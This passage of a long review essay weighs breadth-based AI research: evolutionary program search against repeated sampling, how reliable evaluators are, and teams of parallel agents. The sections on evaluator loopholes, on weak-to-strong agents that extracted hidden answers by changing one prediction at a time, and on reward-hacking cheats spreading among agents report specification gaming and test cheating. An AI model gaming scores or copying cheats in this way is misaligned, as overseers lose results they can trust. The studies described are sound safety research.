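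weight = (a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the score) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring).

A program with the median score gets 0.5 for the first part, so its weight is 0.5 if it has no offspring. A top program with a first part of 0.9 and four offspring has a weight of 0.9/5 = 0.18, so the search picks the median program almost three times as often. This keeps the search from always picking the same program.

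In Lange and colleagues' own tests on circle packing, this rule did better than always starting from the initial program or always improving the best one. Always improving the best program worked well at first but soon stalled.

The 150-program run had the expert hints in its prompt, and the count leaves out the extra model calls that check for novelty and summarise progress. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $12, or 8 cents per program. Their independent samples cost about a cent each.

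### Counting tokens instead of programs

Writing a program by evolution takes more tokens than sampling one independently, because the prompt contains earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, using 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution roughly six times as many tokens.

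Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal tokens and excluded programs that had cheated the evaluator. Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23 to 28%.

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution's average lead fell only from 9% to 7%, because sampling had almost stopped improving and gained little from six times as many attempts. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have increased its lead.

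A lead of 5% can also matter a great deal in mathematics, because a mathematician who wants a record needs the last few percent, even if an engineer who wants a good schedule may not care about them. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary methods led by 4%. If the evaluator's score is proportional to the sum of the radii, that lead is more than 50 times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record.

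*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a search for programs that share out a mobile network's capacity, with 64 attempts per run and ten runs per method. Evolution kept improving, while independent sampling gained little after the first few attempts. The two methods were matched on the number of programs, not tokens, but independent sampling had levelled off, so more attempts would probably not have helped it much.

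### Revising programs without keeping a population

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) included a method that falls between keeping a large population of programs and reusing none. In this method, which they call independent refinement, the model writes a program, sees its test results and error messages, and revises it, for up to six versions. It then starts again from the problem description, without seeing programs from other attempts.

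The researchers gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, about $4, for each of 40 programming contest problems. They registered their predictions in advance and scored the final programs on hidden tests. Their own method, FlashEvolve, also revises programs in short attempts, but most of its attempts start from the best program so far.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
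|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (the researchers' version) | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent refinement beat both independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve by a statistically clear margin. Sampling tested the most programs but never corrected any. ShinkaEvolve did correct programs, but examples from its archive filled almost half of each prompt, so its token budget allowed only 27 programs. It also improved less with each program. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve scored 108 points below FlashEvolve.

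Starting from the best program so far was not clearly better than starting afresh. So on these tasks, building on earlier work helped, but a few corrected drafts were enough and the population added nothing.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) give a possible reason in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They examined 121 evolutionary runs of 100 rounds each. The winning program was typically only four to six steps from the initial one, so most rounds contributed nothing to it directly. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

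Many late improvements came from adjusting numbers in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. A small number of evaluations with such an optimiser could therefore have replaced much of the second half of those runs. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve the score, but the models made them less often.

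### Training the model during the search

In all these methods, the model stays the same and only its prompts change. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also train the model while it works on the problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, has 50 steps. In each step, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions, most of them starting from earlier ones. Training then makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. A run costs about $500.

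Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log(average of e^(βR)),

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the best results count. Suppose a safe approach always earns 1, and a risky one earns 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The safe approach has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β = 2, the formula gives 2 for the safe approach and 3.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one.

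The researchers tested the parts separately on a competition to write fast code for graphics processors. All four versions below wrote 25,600 programs.

| Trains the model | Starts from earlier programs | Best running time |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 microseconds |
| Yes | No | 5,274 microseconds |
| No | Yes | 2,061 microseconds |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 microseconds |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Starting from earlier programs cut the time by 61% without any training, whereas training alone achieved almost nothing. This is some of the clearest evidence for building on earlier candidates, though it comes from a single run of each version on one task. The extra tokens probably don't explain the gain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate about 3,000 tokens for an average prompt and 16,000 for the answer, so including one earlier program adds fairly little to the total.

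The results in mathematics were more mixed. On Paul Erdős's problem about splitting whole numbers into two sets, 25,600 independent samples gave a bound of 0.380906, better than OpenEvolve's 0.380965 with the same number of samples and AlphaEvolve's published 0.380924. OpenEvolve beat independent sampling on two other problems, although its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer. TTT-Discover beat both methods on all three problems, with 0.380876 on the Erdős problem.

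Later work looks for ways to learn during a search with less compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger, fixed model writes the solutions. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps updating a written memory of what has worked instead of training a model, and reports that this is more efficient.

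### When building on earlier candidates should help

Keeping partial progress can save an enormous number of attempts, but each attempt costs more, so the better method depends on the task. Suppose a good solution needs m improvements, each with a chance p of appearing in any one attempt. If an independent sample costs 1 unit, success by sampling costs 1/p^m on average. Evolution adds the improvements one at a time, at 1 unit per attempt for the first and 6 units per attempt for the rest, close to the ratio that Oved and colleagues measured. Its average cost is

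1/p + 6(m − 1)/p.

| Improvements needed | Sampling, p = 50% | Evolution, p = 50% | Sampling, p = 10% | Evolution, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 100 | 70 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 1,000 | 130 |
| 6 | 64 | 62 | 1,000,000 | 310 |

When the model finds each improvement easily, repeated sampling takes less compute than evolution on tasks that need up to about five improvements. If each improvement is hard to find, evolution takes less compute even when a task needs only two. A stronger model is more likely to find each improvement, so a task that needed evolution with one model may not need it with the next.

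The calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score and none leads to a dead end. So evolution should help most on tasks like the Heilbronn problem and the graphics code, where a decent first attempt is easy to write and many small changes each raise the score.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would use problems still open when it begins, and give every method the same model, prompt, formulation and evaluator. It would compare independent sampling, short refinements, conditioned sampling and full evolution at equal total cost, including the cost of evaluation. Adding one feature at a time would show whether any benefit comes from feedback, reusing programs, favouring good ones or keeping the population varied. Xu and colleagues came closest to this design, but their budget was $4 per problem and they used contest tasks that people had already solved well.

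Such a test is expensive when successes are rare. Suppose one method reaches a record in 3% of its runs, about the rate at which FunSearch found its record cap set, and another does so in 6%. Researchers would need about 750 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. At FunSearch's estimated price of $800 to $1,400 per run, those 1,500 runs would cost between $1.2 million and $2.1 million for a single problem.

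## How far breadth depends on a reliable check

All the search methods in those comparisons had a program to score their candidates, but most research questions have no such program. No script can determine whether a drug will help patients or whether an explanation of an experiment is correct, so researchers rely on weaker checks, such as another model's assessment. When there are thousands of candidates, even a small flaw in the check can let through more bad answers than good ones.

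### The arithmetic of false results

Suppose many instances produce 10,000 candidate answers, and 10 of them are good. A check that passes all 10 good answers and 1% of the bad ones would accept about 110 answers, and about 100 of those would be bad.

The share of accepted answers that are good is

pt / (pt + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of candidates that are good, t is the share of good candidates that pass, and f is the share of bad candidates that pass. The table shows the effect of a stricter check on the same 10,000 candidates.

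| Bad answers that pass | False answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 91% |

Most accepted answers will be good only if the check passes bad answers at a lower rate than good answers occur, which here means passing fewer than one in a thousand bad answers. The rarer good answers are, the stricter the check has to be. This is a problem because people mostly turn to thousands of tries when good answers are rare.

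Producing more candidates makes it more likely that some false answer gets through, but it doesn't make the average accepted answer worse, because the number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. With the 1% check, 100 candidates have a 63% chance of including at least one false answer that passes, but less than a 10% chance of including a good answer.

A second check with the same error rate would cut the 100 false answers to one if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. If it repeated half of the first check's mistakes, 50 false answers would remain. Another copy of the same model may repeat many of those mistakes, so it may help much less than a check with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes.

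These figures assume that bad answers pass the check by accident. But in population-based search, a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator scores highly and appears in later prompts, so the next candidates may exploit the flaw even better.

### Loopholes in exact evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen on several of their 67 problems, even though ordinary code did the scoring. One problem was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large graph can contain, given its share of all possible lines. Mathematicians already know the answer, which is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and AlphaEvolve's goal was to minimize that area.

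AlphaEvolve's area came out smaller than the area under the true curve, which should have been impossible. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points to cut off as much of these bulges as it could. All the graphs were valid but the lines between them were not, so the researchers replaced the lines with ones that provably never fall below the true curve. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer.

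They could spot the error because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, the same score might have looked like a new record.

Other problems had different loopholes, some of which the researchers anticipated.

| Problem | Loophole | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Find a function with a high value for a certain integral | Very irregular functions mislead the numerical integration | Allow only step functions of limited height (proposed afterwards) |
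| Make seven cylinders touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | Require all contacts to lie inside a fixed box |
| Find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others | Corners crowd together or move very far apart | Fix the polygon's overall size and penalise very short sides |

Rounding errors are a common weakness in checks because exact arithmetic is slow. One solution is to search with a fast, approximate evaluator and apply a strict one to the best result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* did this by converting the final solution to fractions and replacing each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. For the touching balls, Georgiev and colleagues instead used a theorem that guarantees an exact arrangement exists if the remaining overlaps are small enough.

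A strict final check doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a formula to measure progress as a procedure simplifies a geometric shape step by step. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve used a count of the objects created so far, which changes as the procedure runs whether or not the shape is getting simpler.

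A correct score can also mislead people about untested cases. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve found sets of numbers that seemed to beat a known growth rate. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the sets and would disappear as the sets grew.

A surprising score sometimes exposes a human mistake. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's search could not rule out as many cases as the researchers expected. They had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. The results led them to two new conjectures, which another mathematician later proved.

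Even with an exact evaluator, people have to decide what to measure. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), mathematicians are responsible for designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

### Nine agents working on an open research question

Anthropic tested parallel agents on a question in AI safety research whose answers can be scored numerically, but whose best answer is unknown. The question is how to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, mistakes included, so that the strong model ends up better than the weak one. Researchers study this because it resembles a problem people may one day face, supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

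Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score here is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

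The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 0.97 within five days. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, posted findings to a shared forum, and could download the others' code. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent time, or $22 an hour.

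The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the code for the human baselines and could invent new methods. Still, the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is very large, and the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

### Different directions for different agents

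Wen and colleagues also compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different research direction and let the agents in the other choose their own. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

To find out why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families. Without assigned directions, the agents quickly concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Assigned directions kept the team's ideas varied. This supports OpenAI's decision to give its groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, though the comparison included only one team with assigned directions and one without.

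The directions worked best when they were vague. In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much slower progress with them. Many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, and agents committed to one could not use an early failure to choose a better idea. Agents also did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they each planned their own experiments.

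The score alone often gave too little information to guide the research. If training fails because its settings make the numbers grow out of control, an evolutionary search gets only a low score and may abandon the whole idea. An agent that reads the training log can correct the settings and try again. Shared findings were most useful when every agent had a full local copy, because agents could then come across results they would not have thought to search for.

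### How the agents gamed the score

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and some of them used it to extract correct answers. They changed only one prediction at a time, so if the score rose, the new prediction was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model. Selecting lucky results had also produced the disappointing agent designs in Gideoni and colleagues' tests.

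Other shortcuts avoided the research question. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On programming problems, agents could write tests and run the code against them, so they didn't need the weak teacher or the strong student. They also worked out which models' solutions were more often right.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of research. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

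The researchers chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game than mathematics or programming. But after so many submissions, its test data no longer provided an independent check. Testing the methods on other tasks gives better evidence. The researchers could adjust a method's settings for a new task but not the method itself. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes Anthropic's figures for the best method.

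| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chat preferences, where the agents developed the method | 0.97 of the gap |
| Mathematics | 0.94 of the gap |
| Programming | 0.47 of the gap |
| Training Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system (a different method) | 0.5 points better, within the range of chance |

The mathematics result suggests that the agents had found a useful method, and even 0.47 on programming was twice the human baseline. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

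The test with Claude Sonnet 4 used a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preference. They also say the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models. They think the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measurements that agents can't game.

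### Hypotheses ranked by a tournament

Some systems start without a score, so they create one by asking a model to compare candidates. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does this for scientific hypotheses. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, others criticise or revise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs through a simulated debate.

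The results give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. If one hypothesis is rated d points above another, its expected chance of winning the next comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A proposal rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of winning a comparison between them. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system worked, with no sign of levelling off. But a model makes the comparisons, and Gottweis and colleagues state that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". If the model favoured long, detailed proposals, ratings would rise as proposals became longer, whether or not the proposals were right.

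A small expert review provided some outside evidence. Biomedical researchers ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

Laboratory tests are a much stronger check. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and experts chose which ones to test on cells. In separate work, it suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring), and researchers tested these targets on lab-grown liver tissue.

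| Suggestions | Tested | Showed the hoped-for effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

Six of the 11 had an effect. Experts had chosen the 11 from the system's top suggestions, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the tournament.

KIRA6, the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of test. It halved growth in one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for the non-cancerous control cells. That is promising because a low dose could harm the cancer and spare other cells. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug affected the control cells more strongly than those cancers. In tests of seven drug combinations, the drugs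 mostly reinforced each other in one type of leukaemia cell, but some worked against each other in another type.

Co-Scientist was also asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which a research team had already worked out but not yet published. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's finding. This is a good check because the team's answer came from experiments, but it covers only one case.

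A weak judge can still save a laboratory a lot of work. Suppose that 1% of a system's hypotheses are right, but 10% of those the judge ranks highest are right. A laboratory that can run 30 tests would find about three correct hypotheses by testing the highest-ranked ones, but would usually find none by choosing at random. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a system for biological research that uses Elo ratings to decide which hypotheses to test first, but doesn't treat the ratings as evidence that a hypothesis is true. A model compares the hypotheses, and the four with the highest ratings in each round are then tested against patient data.

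### Kosmos and the weakness of interpretation

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, starts with a dataset and a research goal and runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse the data or read the literature. Their summaries go into a shared record, which the system uses to choose the next tasks. An average run produces 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers.

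In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to reproduce it or find support for it themselves.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |
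| All statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The difference still makes sense, because a scientist can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, while an interpretation often goes beyond what the analysis or the paper shows.

In one run, for example, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and, like the scientists who had collected the data, concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the cells were not making more of these building blocks from scratch. The data were not enough to establish this, because they showed the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the cells produced it.

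Research groups that worked with Kosmos reported that longer runs produced more valuable findings, up to the 20 cycles they tested. Longer runs probably also produce more false statements. At 79.4% accuracy, about 21 of every 100 statements are false. Every statement in a report cites its code or source, which makes errors easier to find, but a person still has to check them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

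Agents that share their work can also share ways to get past a check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

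Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. He then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, where an automatic check marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of the team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

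Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, so other agents could learn from them how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random after the start, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments that changed only the record. The result also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated.

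Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label a teammate's cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the models differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. However, Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

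These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, where honest code can usually pass the tests and agents can copy it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a large team is likely to find a cheat without help. If each of 256 agents has a 1% chance of finding a loophole alone, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and agents can then pass it on to the rest. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then.

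### Which check each form of breadth needs

Plain repeated sampling works only if the check passes bad answers less often than the model produces good ones. The Lean proof checker or a thorough set of software tests can be that strict, but a model's opinion usually can't be when only one answer in a thousand is good.

Population-based search needs a score that rises with partial progress. Because the search tries thousands of ways to raise that score, it is likely to find any loophole in it, so researchers should check the winning result with a test the search did not use. For a mathematical construction, that test can be exact arithmetic. For a research method like those of the Claude agents, it means testing on new data and preferably on a new task.

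When teams of agents share or divide their work, they need to check each result before other agents build on it. The Fermat project used Lean and reviewers for this. If no program can check the results, agents can work separately until someone has tested their findings.

When agents collect evidence or propose hypotheses, a fallible judge can decide what people should examine first. The number of confirmed results then depends on how many experiments or expert reviews people can do. If a laboratory can test only five drugs, ten times as many suggestions will help only if the judge can pick five better ones from the longer list.

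## Whether the number of agents, the model or human guidance did the work

Lean's acceptance of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the proof is correct, but not why the agents could find it. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, but it also changed several other things in the same week and never published a run with fewer agents. Anthropic has not published such a run for its zeta or Fermat results either.

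### What else changed in the Navier–Stokes run

The model is an obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI had been training it since 28 August and describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The company says it started the effort for two reasons, this "step change in performance" and the rumour about the Millennium problems. But it has not reported what 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra would have achieved. Astra formalised the finished proof in Lean, so it could work through the argument in detail, but that is much easier than finding the proof.

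OpenAI did not say when it switched its agents to the further trained version of the model, or whether the successful group already had its main ideas by then. Even if it had given a date, the effect of the switch would be hard to isolate, because the number of agents and their prompts changed within the same few days.

The human decision with the clearest effect was to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler proof. This also increased the number of agents working on it, since OpenAI moved them from other problems. The effort was large partly because earlier work had gone well, so it is harder to treat its size as an independent cause.

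OpenAI's staff also carried ideas between groups. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". The successful group received prompts built from other groups' insights, but OpenAI did not specify which unsuccessful groups also did. If they all did, the prompts may have been necessary, but they can't explain why only one group succeeded.

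The groups varied in size, and OpenAI gave the size of only the successful one. Suppose there was one group of 10,000 agents and ten groups of 1,000, and every agent worked alone with the same small chance of finding the proof. The large group would be the first to succeed half the time. Outsiders would need the sizes and results of all the groups to find out whether large groups did better than expected from their size alone.

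The run also followed much human work. According to Willison, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively, before a breakthrough on 15 August. The pair and OpenAI's agents could both draw on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity of their methods doesn't show that the pair's work helped the agents.

OpenAI first said it was unlikely but possible that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not most of the earlier work. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used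 their data and was not accusing anyone.

The paper names only the company as its author, which doesn't help with attribution. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that readers can't tell where the strategy came from or what the staff and the agents each contributed.

### Two results with one or two names on them

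On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he and Buckmaster announced that a fluid can form a Navier–Stokes singularity without any outside force. Tao (2026) lists both results with their Lean proofs in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and notes that Alpöge used an internal AI model for the Riemann hypothesis. A day after the announcements, Lean users certified the Riemann hypothesis proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

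One person can direct many instances, so the fact that few people signed these results doesn't show that a single instance is enough. In August, the Anthropic employee who asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis started about a thousand agents in one session and 60 in the next.

The number of instances behind either November result does not seem to be public. In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement, Grey Enlightenment criticises Alpöge for not disclosing how much computing he used and argues that the size of the proof implies a lot of parallel work. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and an unpublished draft in ordinary mathematical writing runs to more than 250,000 pages, enough to fill a million-token context window about 100 times. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 Lean files without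 errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A rough estimate supports the blogger's argument. The Fermat agents produced about 460 output tokens for every line of finished Lean. At that rate, 17.4 million lines would take about 8 billion tokens. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own timeline, which runs for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. If the Navier–Stokes agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 380,000 agent-hours, each wrote about 95 tokens a second. At the same speed, writing 8 billion tokens in 41 days would require about 24 agents working day and night. The real number could be several times higher or lower, but a single agent is unlikely.

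The Navier–Stokes result provides less evidence on this question. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, describes a 79-page paper on the version of the problem that many mathematicians consider the real one. The proof starts with a computed flow that approximately repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected routes to the result, so the pair did not need a large team to discover the general strategy, though they may have needed one to carry it out.

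### How much the mathematician mattered

In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, he was working on a way to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, for a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, a length Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

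Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises another article by Kakaes, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, when someone who is not a mathematician gave it mostly encouragement. In November, Alpöge, a mathematician who supplied ideas, got the full proof. Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference, but the model may have been stronger by then, and Alpöge may have had more computing power.

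Alpöge also had newer mathematics to build on. His timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement about a determinant named after Sergei Stepanov, and his argument derives from one of Stepanov's methods. Most of the evidence about Alpöge's role comes from his own account, and experts told Quanta Magazine that the outline of the argument didn't make sense to them. Until they understand the proof, they can't judge which steps were hard or how much his guidance contributed to them.

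### Whether stronger models need teams less

If the results depend mostly on the model, teams might become less useful as models improve. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a decline on three standard tests, two of short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). It compares ChatGPT results from the papers that introduced the team designs with its own results for the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash.

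| Test | ChatGPT: one agent | ChatGPT: team | Errors removed | Gemini: one agent | Gemini: team | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% | 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% | 80.8% | 6% |
| GSM8K | 77% | 85% | 35% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 13% |

When one agent already solves 94% of a test, a team can add at most 6 points, so some decline in the gain from using a team is inevitable. But the Gemini teams also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, which that limit doesn't explain.

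The decline may still be exaggerated. Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original gain from the team design they used on MBPP, so they rewrote its prompts and dropped one of its three agents. In their direct comparison of two Gemini models, moving from 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash increased the number of problems that both the team and the single agent solved. The number that only the team solved and the number that only the single agent solved each stayed about the same, so the team's net advantage, which is the difference between them, can't have changed much.

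Teams also kept a clear advantage on AIME, where a Gemini 2.0 Flash team scored 38.3% and a single agent 25.0%. The team used about 20 times as many tokens, so one agent might have scored as high with more attempts. But teams don't always do much better on hard tasks. On the hard version of BigCodeBench, another programming test, the single agent solved only 22.3% of the tasks and the team 23.0%.

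Gao and colleagues suggest trying one agent first and using a team only if a check rejects the answer. On AIME, this matched the team's score with 20% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, where one agent is usually enough, it used 88% fewer tokens than the team and scored slightly higher.

One agent can also perform all of a team's roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns the roles into "skills", which the agent selects as needed. On GSM8K, HumanEval and a set of multi-hop questions, this agent was about as accurate as the teams and used 54% fewer tokens on average. That suggests the instructions for each role mattered more on these tests than having separate instances. But the tests are old and easy for current models.

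Results from newer models on harder tasks don't show a steady decline in the benefit of using a team of agents. On BrowseComp, using a team eliminated a larger share of errors with Claude Mythos 5 than with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. However, the teams probably had larger budgets than the single agents, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

A stronger model can raise or lower the value of extra attempts, depending on how hard the task is. Suppose ten agents try a problem independently and a perfect check identifies any success.

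| Chance that one agent succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
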